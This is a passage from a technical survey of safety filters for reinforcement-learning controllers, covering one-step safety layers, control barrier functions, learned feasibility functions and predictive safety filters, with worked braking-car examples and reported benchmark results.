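The checks so far only accept or reject an action, but an RL policy has to produce one at every step. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) proposed a "safety layer", a short calculation that changes the policy's action as little as possible to make it safe. Many later safety filters for neural-network policies build on this idea or use it as a baseline.

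The layer does not need a model of the whole system. Each limit applies to one measurable quantity $c_i$, such as a temperature or the distance to a wall, with a cap $C_i$. (For a distance, which must not become too small, the sign is reversed.) The model predicts only how this quantity changes:

$$c_i(x_{t+1}) \approx c_i(x_t) + g_i(x_t)\cdot u_t.$$

A neural network computes $g_i$, the sensitivity of the quantity to each component of the action. The sensitivity can depend on the state in a complicated way, but the effect of the action is always linear. For a proposed action $\bar u$, the layer then looks for the closest action whose predicted values all stay below their caps. If at most one cap is active, meaning that only one of them forces a change, the answer is

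$$\lambda_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{c_i + g_i\cdot \bar u - C_i}{g_i \cdot g_i}\right), \qquad u = \bar u - \lambda_{j}\, g_{j},$$

where $j$ is the limit with the largest $\lambda$. The numerator is the predicted excess over the cap. The correction moves the action in the direction that reduces the excess fastest, and stops when the excess is zero.

For example, suppose a ball is at 0.85, its position is capped at 0.9, and each unit of velocity towards the wall moves it by 0.1 per step. The policy proposes a velocity of 1.0 towards the wall and 0.3 along it. The predicted position is 0.95, so $\lambda = 0.05/0.01 = 5$, and the corrected velocity is 0.5 towards the wall and still 0.3 along it. The ball ends the step at the cap.

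If the ball is also at 0.88 in the second direction, with the same cap, the proposed 0.3 would take it to 0.91. Two caps are then active, but the formula corrects only the first. Dalal and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume one active cap for an object moving among obstacles, since usually only one obstacle is closest, and they report no trouble near corners. For other systems, they suggest merging several limits into one quantity or trying every combination of active limits, which is practical if only a few can be active together.

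The formula also puts no limits on the action, so the correction may require more force than the machine has. It divides by the squared sensitivity, which is zero if the action affects the quantity only one step later, as in the counterexample of Lu and colleagues. In that case no correction exists. The model also has no term for changes that happen without any action, so for a zero action it predicts that nothing changes, even if the object is drifting towards a wall at high speed.

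### Four tasks without a violation

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks. In two, a ball follows a moving target along a line or inside a cube, and the policy sets its velocity. In the other two, a spaceship flies to a target in a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena, and the policy sets the thrust of its engines. An episode ends if the object crosses a boundary. For each task, they trained the sensitivity networks on 1,000 episodes of random actions before RL began.

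They tested DDPG, a standard RL algorithm, on its own, with the layer, and with a penalty for coming near the boundaries. For the penalty, they tried six widths of the penalised zone and kept the best for each task, but with every width a significant share of episodes still ended in a violation. With the layer, there were no violations in any of the 10 runs on any of the four tasks. The layer also sped up learning, and in the spaceship tasks only the variant with the layer learned to reach the target. Without the layer, crashes kept sending the ship back to the start before it could find the reward.

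The thrust tasks are the more interesting ones for one-step safety. Velocity changes a ball's position within the step, so the form of the model fits almost perfectly. Thrust changes the velocity first and the position mostly later, so a correction at the wall itself would come too late. Dalal and colleagues dealt with this by moving the caps inwards, by 0.05 in a corridor of width 1, so that the layer starts to correct a few steps before the ship reaches the wall. (They used a gap of 0.1 in the ball tasks.)

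Such a gap serves as a stopping distance, so it is sufficient only if the object can always stop within it. A gap of 40 m was enough for the car at 20 m/s, but at 30 m/s the car needs 90 m. Damping and limited thrust limit the spaceship's speed, so a fixed gap can work there. However, Dalal and colleagues do not derive the gap from these quantities, and anyone applying the layer to a faster or heavier machine would have to choose a new one.

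*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) states that the method "guaranteed zero constraint violations during training on those tasks". The experiments better support the claim that the method had no violations than the claim that it guaranteed none. Dalal and colleagues prove that their formula solves the correction problem for the learned model, but they do not bound the difference between that model and the real system, whereas Lu and colleagues bound it with $\varepsilon$. The plotted violation counts come from evaluation episodes that alternated with the training episodes. They also leave out the 1,000 episodes of random actions, which could end in violations. Dalal and colleagues justify letting episodes end this way by comparison with a plant where a cautious backup system takes over at a conservative limit, before any real damage.

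They also found that when they held one random action fixed through each episode of data collection, the network predicted validation data more accurately than when they varied the actions, but the safety layer performed worse. $\lambda_{\min}$ captures the same problem for the linear model. A low prediction error on monotonous data is weak evidence that a model can predict the effect of an action the policy has not tried.

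### Later tests of one-step layers

In 2023, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested the safety layer on six other tasks, with five runs each (*Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*). The table gives the share of unsafe steps in test episodes after training.

| Task | No safety method | Safety layer |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot with a speed limit | 95.34% | 12.73% |
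| Balancing a pole with limited angular velocity | 12.89% | 6.98% |
| Quadrotor on a path inside a permitted area | 48.40% | 18.79% |
| Moving to a goal among hazards | 5.41% | 5.17% |
| Robot arm pushing a cube past an obstacle | 12.56% | 6.28% |
| Driving in traffic | 3.81% | 2.59% |

The layer reduced violations in every task, but they remained far above zero, and among the hazards they barely fell. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to error in the linear approximation and to the correction considering only the next step. Their own method, which corrects actions using a learned estimate of long-run cost, had at most 1.49% unsafe steps in any task.

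This comparison puts the layer at a disadvantage because Dalal and colleagues designed it for smooth physical quantities. Zhang and colleagues instead gave every method a binary signal, 1 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise, to avoid hand-making signals for each task. A distance that shrinks from 0.2 m to 0.1 m gives a warning, but the binary signal is 0 at both distances. The results therefore show how the layer performs without a smooth signal, and they cannot separate the effect of the missing signal from the effect of looking only one step ahead.

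*Safety Guided Policy Optimization*, by Kim, Kim and colleagues, provides better evidence on the second point. Their signal is the distance to the nearest hazard, and their linear model includes a term for changes that do not depend on the action. In a simulated navigation task, they compared a filter that predicts only the next step with filters that also predict the distance at later steps, up to 41 steps ahead. Filters that used more of these predictions had fewer violations, with little difference in the overall score. They also tested a version in which the policy does not learn to imitate the corrected actions, which they equate with the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues. This version violated the safety constraint at the end of training. Kim and colleagues conclude that the imitation is critical for accurate predictions, which may deteriorate when the proposed and corrected actions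 are far apart.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) tested a different type of learned filter and also found a drawback to looking only one step ahead. It compared horizons of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps on flat and uneven ground, with noise on the actions or sudden pushes. All four versions improved on the unfiltered policy, but the one-step version tended to succeed less often under stronger disturbances. The 50-step version was sometimes too cautious, and the 25-step version gave the most consistent results. These are task success rates, so they measure safety only indirectly.

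The quality of the dynamics model also matters, though in one test it mattered less than might be expected. *V-OCBF* (2025) varied the model behind a filter for a simulated ground vehicle. The filter uses a barrier function, which imposes a condition on one step that is meant to keep later steps safe too. The safety rate was 99.52% with the true dynamics, 98.28% with the normal learned model, and 96.32% with a model trained for a quarter as long, which had three times the normal model's prediction error. Even the true dynamics left a failure rate of about 0.5%, so a better model alone would not have eliminated failures.

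*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a much worse result on a simulated walking robot, where its learned one-step filter cut the violation rate from 77.8% to 37.0%. A method with no filter, only an adjustable penalty for violations during training, reached 3.34% with a similar reward. The filter's allowance for model error was large compared with the robot's usual distance from the limit. Once the robot was far enough inside the unsafe region, the filter's condition accepted every action. On two simpler systems, a pole on a cart and a quadrotor, the same filter rarely had to relax its condition.

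Results are better where designers can turn the safety limit into a limit on the action. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) uses a safety layer to keep a drone's acceleration inside an ellipse, which is sufficient to keep the drone clear of the walls. Without the layer, one trained policy touched the wall six times, all at the same bend. Adding the layer to the same policy prevented all six contacts. Early in training, about two thirds of the policy's proposals broke the limit, but every acceleration the drone applied satisfied it to numerical precision. The drawback is that the layer still corrected about two fifths of the proposals after training on the full dataset, often when the drone was not heading for a collision.

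A filter also needs a rule for states in which no correction works. *CALOS* (2026), a safety layer for quadrotors, handles five limits together by trying the combinations of active limits, much as Dalal and colleagues suggested. If no combination gives a valid action, the quadrotor carries out the policy's original proposal, reduced to what the motors can deliver. This protects the motors but leaves the action without a safety correction.

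*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) similarly says that a correction layer gives no hard guarantee without a fallback. In its power-system example, the largest voltage violation was about 1% of the nominal voltage, within the permitted operating band. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a fallback used in cooling trials in two commercial buildings. The learned controller only recommended settings to the existing control system, and when it had no safe action left, it handed control back to the building's ordinary operating rules.

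## When does a one-step check secure every later step?

The safety layer of Dalal and colleagues only keeps the next measurement below a cap, so it can lead to a state with no acceptable action. In theory, a one-step check avoids such states if it requires the next state to lie in a control invariant set $S$ inside the constraint set.

The proof is by induction. Suppose the system starts in $S$ and the controller takes only actions for which $f(x_t, u_t, w) \in S$ for every $w \in W$. If the state at step $t$ is in $S$, such an action exists, and the next state is also in $S$. Every later state is therefore in $S$ and within the limits.

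The proof assumes that $S$ is control invariant under the limits on the actions, that the controller can predict the next state, and that nothing goes wrong between steps. Each assumption can fail in practice.

### The barrier condition

A controller needs a quick way to test whether a state is in $S$. A control barrier function $h$ provides one, since $h(x) \geq 0$ exactly when $x$ is in $S$. The usual condition on the next state is

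$$h(x_{t+1}) \geq (1-\gamma)\,h(x_t), \qquad 0 < \gamma \leq 1.$$

For $h$ to be a barrier function, every state with $h \geq 0$ must lie in the constraint set, and some allowed action from each such state must meet the condition. Applying the condition $t$ times gives $h(x_t) \geq (1-\gamma)^t h(x_0)$, which is never negative if the system starts in $S$. With $\gamma = 1$, the condition only requires the next state to be in $S$. A smaller $\gamma$ also limits how fast the system may approach the edge of $S$.

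A safety filter built on this condition picks the allowed action closest to the proposed action $\bar u_t$:

$$u_t = \arg\min_{u} \lVert u - \bar u_t \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(f(x_t,u)) \geq (1-\gamma)\,h(x_t).$$

For the braking car, $h = d - v^2/10$ is the distance that would be left in front of the wall if the car braked fully from now until it stopped. With steps of 0.1 s and an acceleration $a$ (negative for braking), the motion of the car gives

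$$h_{t+1} - h_t = -0.1v - 0.02va - 0.005a - 0.001a^2.$$

Under full braking, $a = -5$, the terms cancel and $h$ stays the same. Every gentler action lowers $h$, so $h$ can never increase while the car is moving towards the wall. Here $\gamma$ is the largest share of the remaining distance that the car may use in one step.

Suppose the car is 45 m from the wall at 20 m/s, so that $h = 5$, and its policy always wants to accelerate at 3 m/s². One such step reduces $h$ to 1.78, which passes the test $h \geq 0$. A second step would reduce it to −1.50, which fails the test, although the car would still be about 41 m from the wall. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the next value must be at least 4, so the car must brake at about 2.5 m/s² on the first step. The table gives the acceleration that each filter would choose, in m/s², and the resulting value of $h$.

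| Step | Acceleration, $\gamma = 1$ | $h$ after the step | Acceleration, $\gamma = 0.2$ | $h$ after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.78 | −2.5 | 4.00 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 0 | −3.0 | 3.20 |
| 3 | −5.0 | 0 | −3.3 | 2.56 |
| 4 | −5.0 | 0 | −3.6 | 2.05 |

Both cars stop in time if the model is exact. The filter with $\gamma = 1$ switches from acceleration to full braking within two steps and then has no margin, while the filter with $\gamma = 0.2$ brakes earlier and more smoothly.

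Yang and colleagues found the same difference in simulated emergency braking. When the constraints only required the next state to stay in the set, the car kept its speed until it reached the edge, but under the barrier condition it slowed down earlier. A barely trained RL policy also passed the looser check in many states from which it later crashed, whereas the states where it passed the barrier check were nearly the same as those from which it stayed safe. A small $\gamma$ therefore seems useful while a policy is still unreliable, because the check fails well before the crash.

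The choice of $h$ matters as much as the choice of $\gamma$. The car in those simulations can brake at 10 m/s², so its stopping distance is $0.05v^2$, which gives $h = d - 0.05v^2$. Yang and colleagues also tried $h = d - 0.5v^2$, and the car braked immediately. At 10 m/s, this function requires a distance of 50 m, although the car can stop in 5 m.

### Functions that fail as barriers

The simplest candidate for the car is the distance to the wall, $h = d$. With $\gamma = 0.2$ and a speed of 20 m/s, the condition accepts every action down to about 10.1 m from the wall and rejects every action, including full braking, below about 9.9 m. The car moves 2 m per step, so it will usually go from having no restriction to having no acceptable action in one step.

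This candidate fails because braking, like the spaceship's thrust, changes the speed before it changes the distance. The *relative degree* of $h$ is the number of times one must differentiate $h$ with respect to time before the action appears. The distance has relative degree two, but the basic barrier condition requires relative degree one. In discrete time, one can instead count the steps before an action affects $h$. A barrier condition on $y$ alone would fail in the two-variable system of Lu and colleagues, where actions take effect one step late.

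A standard remedy, the high-order barrier function, builds a new function from $h$ and its rate of change. For the distance $d$, this could be $h_1 = \dot d + 0.5d = 0.5d - v$, where $\dot d = -v$ is the rate at which the distance changes. Braking affects $v$ directly, so $h_1$ has the right relative degree. The condition $h_1 \geq 0$ means $d \geq 2v$, the two-second rule that drivers learn.

The two-second rule does not account for the strength of the brakes. To keep $d \geq 2v$ at the edge of the set, the car must brake at about $v/2$ m/s², so brakes of 5 m/s² are enough only up to about 10 m/s. At 20 m/s and 40 m from the wall, the rule requires 9.8 m/s² and the filter has no solution, although full braking would just stop the car in time. At 30 m/s and 60 m, the car still satisfies the rule but needs 90 m to stop. Replacing $0.5d$ with $\sqrt{10d}$ accounts for the braking limit and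 gives the correct set, $d \geq v^2/10$.

The *safety index*, another way of combining a constraint with its rates of change, has the same weakness. Yang and colleagues note that the set it defines is control invariant if actions are unlimited, but that if actions are limited, the index's parameters must satisfy a further condition. When they chose parameters that broke a design rule for limited braking, the car passed the check in some states from which it later failed.

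Small errors in the dynamics can also invalidate a barrier and any proof that relies on it. The simulated car of Yang and colleagues moves each step at the speed it had when the step began, so it travels slightly further than the kinematic formula predicts. The practical effect is small, since stopping from 20 m/s takes 21 m instead of 20 m. But by their equations, full braking lowers $d - 0.05v^2$ by 0.05 m per step instead of leaving it unchanged. With their $\gamma$ of 0.1, no action then meets the barrier condition when $h$ is below 0.5 m, except at very low speeds. They say that they chose this parameter by experience and did not verify the condition.

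### Blind spots and sampling

An action can affect $h$ in most states and still have no immediate effect in a few. Consider an object whose acceleration the controller sets, with position $p$ and speed $v$, and the barrier function $h = 1 - p^2 - v^2$. In continuous time, the filter limits the rate of change

$$\dot h = -2v(p + u).$$

At $p = -1$ and $v = 0$, the object is at the edge of the set and $\dot h$ is zero for every $u$, so the filter accepts any action. This would do no harm if the controller could react instantly, because the filter would start to limit the action as soon as the object moved. But a real controller holds each action for a while. If it holds $u = -2$ for 0.1 s, the object ends at $p = -1.01$ and $v = -0.2$, outside the set. If it holds $u = 2$ for the same time, the object ends at $p = -0.99$ and $v = 0.2$, which is also outside, because the speed grows faster than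 the position recovers.

*Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Incorrect Relative Degree Assumptions* (Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig, 2025) shows that such blind spots are common. If the actions always push in the same directions, and $h$ is smooth and its set is bounded, then every level of $h$ between zero and its maximum contains at least one blind spot. In the example, the action changes only the speed, and the blind spot is where the position is most extreme. The edge of the set runs in the direction of speed there, so the action pushes along the edge and has no immediate effect on $h$.

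Brunke, Zhou and colleagues tested safety filters near these blind spots in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2024). In a simulation with 1,000 updates per second, the policy constantly proposed an action of −0.1. Near the blind spots, the filter's output jumped between values as far apart as −3.20 and 2.04, and the system left the set. This rapid switching, called chattering, occurs because the filter turns off, allows a harmful action, and then overcorrects. On a real miniature quadrotor, which the filter was supposed to keep from falling to the floor, the policy proposed 5% less thrust than hovering needs. The filtered thrust varied from 14% below the hovering value to 37% above it, and the quadrotor also left the set.

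They tried three remedies on the same quadrotor:

- Near a blind spot, the filter followed a backup controller that holds the drone steady. The quadrotor stayed in the set, with much weaker chattering.
- They rotated the set by 30 degrees so that the drone passed the blind spots early and came to rest elsewhere. There was no chattering and no violation of the rotated set. However, a rotated ellipse sticks out of the original one, so a designer has to check that it still respects the real limits.
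- They replaced the ellipse with a smaller set with five straight sides, none of which has a blind spot. The drone briefly left the smaller set but stayed inside the original one. This remedy gives up a large part of the original set.

The later paper uses two barrier functions. Their ellipses are shifted in opposite directions along the speed axis, and the action still affects one barrier where the other has a blind spot. The geometric argument requires a smooth edge, so it does not apply to the overlap of the ellipses, which has sharp corners at the extreme positions. In simulation and on a quadrotor with 60 updates per second, a single barrier led to chattering and violations, while the pair kept the system in the set.

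Brunke and colleagues also derive how long a controller may safely hold an action. They bound how far the state can move during that time and require each barrier to keep a margin that covers the movement. At 10,000 updates per second, margins of 0.0002 and 0.0007 were enough for the two barriers in the simulation. No margin was large enough for the single barrier, because its chattering makes the action change too sharply with the state. At 100 updates per second, the filter had no solution with the margins for the two barriers, although the system behaved much the same without them. The flights at 60 updates per second are therefore probably better evidence for using two barriers than for the bound.

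A discrete-time barrier condition is checked on the predicted state at the end of the step, so it would reject both $u = -2$ and $u = 2$ in the example. But it doesn't cover the states between updates. A car at 20 m/s moves 2 m in 0.1 s, so it could hit a pole 1 m wide without being at the pole at any update. The discrete condition is also harder to solve. In continuous time, the condition is linear in the action for many machines, and the filter solves a simple quadratic problem. He, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *State-action control barrier functions*, note that the discrete version usually lacks this structure, so a solver can be slow or stop at a poor answer.

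### How much error a learned barrier tolerates

Engineers can derive $h$ by hand for a car, but they have no general method for deriving it for most nonlinear systems. One alternative is to fit a neural network to computed examples, but the learned $h$ will itself have some error.

He and colleagues derive a margin that covers this error. Their network estimates $Q(x,u) = h(f(x,u))$, the barrier value after taking action $u$ in state $x$. Suppose its error is at most $\Delta$ everywhere, and that from every state in the set some action leads to a true value of at least $\lambda$. The filter accepts an action if the estimate is at least $\lambda - \Delta$. The action that reaches $\lambda$ always passes, because its estimate can be at most $\Delta$ too low, so the filter always has an action to accept. Any accepted action has a true value of at least $\lambda - 2\Delta$, because its estimate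 can be at most $\Delta$ too high. If $\lambda \geq 2\Delta$, this value is nonnegative, so the next state is in the set and the induction continues.

The dynamics model can also be wrong. If its predictions are off by at most $\kappa$, and $h$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between states, the requirement becomes $\lambda \geq 2\Delta + L\kappa$. The one-step error margins of the previous section can therefore become part of a guarantee for all time, but only if the system has that much slack. The car has none in its largest control invariant set, because full braking at the edge only keeps $h$ at zero.

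He and colleagues tested their filters on a simulated pendulum between elastic walls, with 551 starting states close to the edge of the set. The table gives the share of runs that stayed within the limits for 50 steps, with three controllers proposing the actions.

| Filter | Network imitating a planner | RL policy | Linear feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.52% | 36.66% | 56.99% |
| Learned standard barrier | 63.52% | 39.93% | 57.17% |
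| Learned $Q$, quadratic in the action, no margin | 70.05% | 47.19% | 65.52% |
| The same with the margin $\lambda$ | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Unrestricted network for $Q$ with the margin $\lambda$ | 96.91% | 92.20% | 94.57% |

The learned standard barrier made almost no difference, even though each run started in a state from which safe control was possible and the filter used the exact dynamics. Most of the improvement came from the margin. The unrestricted network can represent more functions than the quadratic version, but He and colleagues attribute its failures to the solver, which did not always find the best action. The quadratic version avoids this problem and took about 1 ms per step.

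The theorem needs a bound on $\Delta$ over all states and actions of interest. Measuring the error on samples only estimates this bound, unless the designer also knows how quickly $h$ and the network can change between samples. The 100% results show that the margin worked from these starting states, but do not establish the bound.

### Functions that summarise all future violations

RL can also produce such a function, without a formula for the stopping distance or even a model of the dynamics. Yang and colleagues call $F$ a *feasibility function* if the region $F(x) \leq 0$ marks states from which the system can stay safe for ever. The sign convention is the reverse of that for $h$, so positive values now mean danger. Barrier functions are feasibility functions once their sign is changed. Others summarise everything that will happen if a given policy $\pi$ keeps running.

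The table lists three of these functions. Here $c(x)$ is 1 if $x$ is outside the constraint set and 0 otherwise, $x'$ is the next state under the policy, and $\rho$ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The last three columns give the values for the car at 20 m/s under full braking, at three distances from the wall. The values are computed with $\rho = 0.99$, assuming that a car that passes the wall stays beyond it.

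| Function | Recursion | 30 m | 39.9 m | 41 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost value: discounted number of violations | $F(x) = c(x) + \rho F(x')$ | 81 | 68 | 0 |
| Reachability: furthest distance past the wall | $F(x) = \max\{-d, F(x')\}$ | 10 | 0.1 | −1 |
| Constraint decay: $\rho^N$, with the first violation after $N$ steps | $F(x) = c(x) + (1-c(x))\rho F(x')$ | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0 |

For full braking, the reachability function equals $-h$, so the car's barrier also summarizes the future under a backup controller. In general, if $F(x) \leq 0$ under some policy, the same holds at the next state under that policy, so the region where $F(x) \leq 0$ is control invariant. A filter can then let a different policy act as long as the next state stays in that region, because the original policy is always available as a fallback.

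A program can use the recursions to learn these functions. It records a state and the next state, computes the right-hand side of the recursion from its current estimate of $F$, and moves its estimate for the first state towards the result. RL programs learn expected rewards in the same way. For the reachability function, the recursion needs an extra discount for this process to converge. Yang and colleagues recommend such functions for systems with many variables or unknown dynamics, and barrier functions for small systems with known dynamics.

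They also warn that a trained network's region may not be invariant, because data are limited, training is imperfect and the network has limited capacity. In the table, the cost value jumps from 68 to 0 at the edge of the safe region, and the constraint decay function jumps from 0.68 to 0. A neural network usually represents a continuous function, so it will smooth out these jumps and blur the boundary that the filter depends on. The reachability function passes through zero gradually, but it requires a signal such as a distance, not just a record of violations.

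A network's output is also rarely exactly zero, so a practical filter would accept states with $F \leq \varepsilon$ for some small threshold $\varepsilon$. With the constraint decay function, this can limit the guarantee to a finite horizon, even if the function is exact. In a doomed state that is still within the limits, $F(x) = \rho F(x')$, so the next value is larger by a factor of $1/\rho$. If the set $F \leq \varepsilon$ contains such states, it is not invariant under the policy. With $\rho = 0.99$, a threshold of 0.01 accepts any state whose first violation is at least 459 steps away. This makes no difference for the car, because at 20 m/s every doomed state leads to a violation within 40 steps and has a value of at least 0.67. A slow leak or a battery running down could take much longer to cause a violation.

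A *safety critic* has a similar form but is used for systems with random behavior. According to Yang and colleagues, it estimates the probability of a future violation. If a filter accepts every action with an estimated violation probability below 5%, the induction no longer applies, because each step may add a new risk of up to 5%.

### A graded measure of future violations

Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, extend the constraint decay function to violations of different sizes. They first combine all the limits into one number $s(x)$, which is 0 if the state satisfies every limit and approaches 1 as the violations grow. Their *constraint aggregation function* then follows the recursion

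$$F(x) = s(x) + \rho\,(1 - s(x))\,\mathbb{E}[F(x')].$$

One can read $s(x)$ as the chance that the run ends at state $x$. Then $F$ is the probability that the run ever ends, with later endings discounted. Suppose a run has two safe states, then two violations with $s = 0.3$ and $s = 0.5$, then only safe states. With $\rho = 0.99$, $F$ at the start is $0.99^2 \cdot 0.3 + 0.99^3 \cdot 0.7 \cdot 0.5 \approx 0.63$. If $s$ can only be 0 or 1, $F$ equals $\rho^N$, the constraint decay function.

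For the exact function $F$, Hao and colleagues prove the properties that the induction needs. $F$ always lies between 0 and 1, and repeating the recursion from any starting guess converges to it. If the dynamics and the policy are deterministic, $F(x) = 0$ exactly when the policy, starting from $x$, stays within the limits forever, and the set of these states is forward invariant under the policy.

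The trained version lacks these properties because the program makes $s$ smooth by replacing the exact size of each violation with an approximation that is slightly positive even in safe states. Hao and colleagues therefore use a small positive threshold instead of zero, and note that their proofs concern the exact measure. The offsets can also add up over time. If a process always ran close to its limit, with $s = 0.001$ at every step, the recursion with $\rho = 0.99$ would give $F \approx 0.09$, although no violation ever occurred. The neural network adds its own error.

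Hao and colleagues' method also differs from a filter in using $F$ to train the policy. Each update combines two directions of change, one that raises the reward and one that lowers $F$. If the directions conflict, the method first removes from each the part that opposes the other. They prove that, with exact gradients and small enough steps, each such update raises the expected reward and lowers the average of $F$ over the starting states. A lower average improves safety but does not guarantee that any particular run stays within the limits.

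In a simulated braking task like the car's, the trained policy stopped in time from all 15 starting states tested, and its cost averaged 1.05% above the optimum. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), an established method that limits the expected total cost, also always stopped in time, but its cost was 39.44% above the optimum. Three other methods failed from at least one starting state. The learned boundary between safe and doomed states followed the true one closely, except in regions that the policy had seldom visited. Even if the 15 starting states had been a random sample, the policy's success from all of them would be consistent with failure from up to about 18% of all states.

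In the harder tests, four simulated robots had to reach goals under safety constraints. The table gives the average episode violation rate near the end of training, over five runs. Feasible region iteration, the second method in the table, learns the constraint decay function.

| Robot | Hao and colleagues | Feasible region iteration | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 4.91% | 4.78% | 50.17% |
| Car | 0.48% | 6.56% | 46.89% |
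| Doggo | 0.30% | 8.29% | 4.79% |
| Racecar | 4.49% | 83.55% | 26.12% |

The new method had the lowest violation rate of the methods tested on every robot except the point robot, where feasible region iteration was slightly better. On the racecar, this caution reduced its reward to 13.86, compared with 17.70 for CPO and 25.86 for feasible region iteration. The new method differs from feasible region iteration in its graded signal, its way of combining the two directions, and its underlying RL algorithm, so the comparison can't show which difference reduced the violations. None of the violation rates is zero, although the exact function would be zero for a policy that never breaks a limit.

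## What does planning several steps ahead add, and what does it cost?

A one-step check relies on a control invariant set. If that set leaves out most of the safe states, the controller brakes far too early, and for most nonlinear systems nobody knows how to compute a large set. A small one is often easy to find. For example, a parked car stays clear of the wall, and a drone hovering well above the floor can keep hovering. A controller that plans several steps ahead can leave such a set for a while, as long as it always has a way back to it.

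The technique comes from *model predictive control* (MPC). An MPC controller uses a dynamics model to plan its next $N$ actions, carries out only the first, and plans again from the state it then measures. Ordinary MPC searches for the plan with the lowest cost. A *predictive safety filter* uses the same kind of planning to check an action proposed by another controller, such as an RL policy.

### A plan that ends in a safe place

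The filter receives the current state $x_t$ and the proposed action $\bar u$, and then works as follows.

1. It searches for a plan $u_0, \dots, u_{N-1}$ whose first action is as close as possible to $\bar u$.
2. For each step $i$ of the plan, it computes a set $R_i$ that contains every state the system could have reached by then, given the disturbances and the model's error. $R_0$ contains only the current state.
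3. It requires each $R_i$ to lie in the constraint set $C$.
4. It requires the last one, $R_N$, to lie in a terminal set $S$, a control invariant set inside $C$ in which a known backup controller $\pi_b$ keeps the system.
5. It applies $u_0$, stores the rest of the plan and starts again at the next step. If it then finds no new plan, it continues with the stored one and switches to the backup controller when the stored plan runs out.

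In symbols, the filter solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \lVert u_0 - \bar u\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(R_i,u_i,W)\subseteq R_{i+1},\quad R_i \subseteq C,\quad R_N \subseteq S.$$

For the braking car, the simplest terminal set is all states in which the car is stationary and not past the wall. In the barrier example, the car was 45 m from the wall at 20 m/s and could still stop before the wall after one step of acceleration at 3 m/s². A predictive filter would also allow that action, but the plan takes 42 steps. With a horizon of 20 steps, the car can stop from 10 m/s at most, so at 20 m/s the filter finds no plan even if the wall is a kilometre away.

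A larger terminal set allows a shorter plan. Suppose the designer knows the stopping distance for speeds up to 10 m/s, so that $S$ contains the states with $v \leq 10$ and $d \geq v^2/10$. Twenty steps of braking are then enough from 20 m/s, because the car only has to slow to 10 m/s. If $S$ were the largest control invariant set, a one-step plan would be enough, and the filter would reduce to the one-step check of the previous section.

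### Why there is always a next plan

The filter would be of little use if it could find a plan now and none a moment later. The proof that this cannot happen is short if the model is exact. Suppose that at step $t$ the filter has a valid plan $u_0, \dots, u_{N-1}$ with predicted states $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_N$, where $x_N$ is in $S$. The system carries out $u_0$ and arrives at $x_1$. Now drop the first action and append the backup controller's:

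$$u_1,\; u_2,\; \dots,\; u_{N-1},\; \pi_b(x_N).$$

This plan passes through $x_2, \dots, x_N$, which were already within the limits under the old plan. It ends at $f(x_N, \pi_b(x_N))$, which is in $S$ because the backup controller never takes the state out of $S$. So a valid plan exists at step $t+1$, and by induction at every later step. This property is called recursive feasibility. The filter doesn't have to use the shifted plan, and will usually find one closer to the policy's proposed action.

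The terminal set is needed only for the last action. Without it, $x_N$ might be a state with no safe action, and the shifted plan would then be one action short.

The states with a valid plan also form a control invariant set, since each has an action that leads to another such state. A predictive filter therefore performs a one-step check on a large invariant set. The set has no explicit description, so the filter tests whether a state belongs to it by searching for a plan.

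With disturbances, the system does not arrive exactly at $x_1$, so the shifted plan starts in the wrong place. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, solve this for linear systems with bounded disturbances. They plan states $z_i$ and actions $v_i$ as if there were no disturbances, then apply the action $u = v_i + K(x - z_i)$, where the added term pulls the system back towards the plan. They also compute a set $\Omega$ that the deviation $x - z_i$ never leaves once it is inside. The plan must stay far enough from every limit to leave room for any deviation in $\Omega$.

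The new plan may start at any $z_0$ within $\Omega$ of the measured state. After one step, the previous plan's $z_1$ meets this condition whatever the disturbance was, so the shifted plan is still valid and recursive feasibility holds.

Recursive feasibility is harder to show for nonlinear learned models. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, use a Gaussian process for the unknown part of the dynamics and ellipsoids for the sets $R_i$. They say they cannot directly show recursive feasibility without further assumptions, for example on the backup controller. The backup controller keeps the real system in $S$, but the ellipsoid around the predicted state is larger than the set of states the system can reach, and after one more step it may extend outside $S$. The planner would then reject a safe plan.

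The stored plan still keeps the system safe. Koller and colleagues prove that, if the model's error bounds hold, this plan leads the system back to $S$ whether or not the planner ever finds another. Recursive feasibility is therefore sufficient but not necessary for lasting safety. The stored plan also helps if the solver fails for another reason, such as running out of time.

Wabersich and Zeilinger use the stored plan in the same way in a version of their filter whose terminal set need not be invariant. From every state in the set, a known controller must keep the system within its limits forever, but the state may leave the set along the way. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019) relaxed their own terminal set condition similarly in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*. The weaker condition matters in practice because, according to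 the 2018 paper, a suitable set and controller are difficult to find for general systems.

### A spring with the wrong parameters

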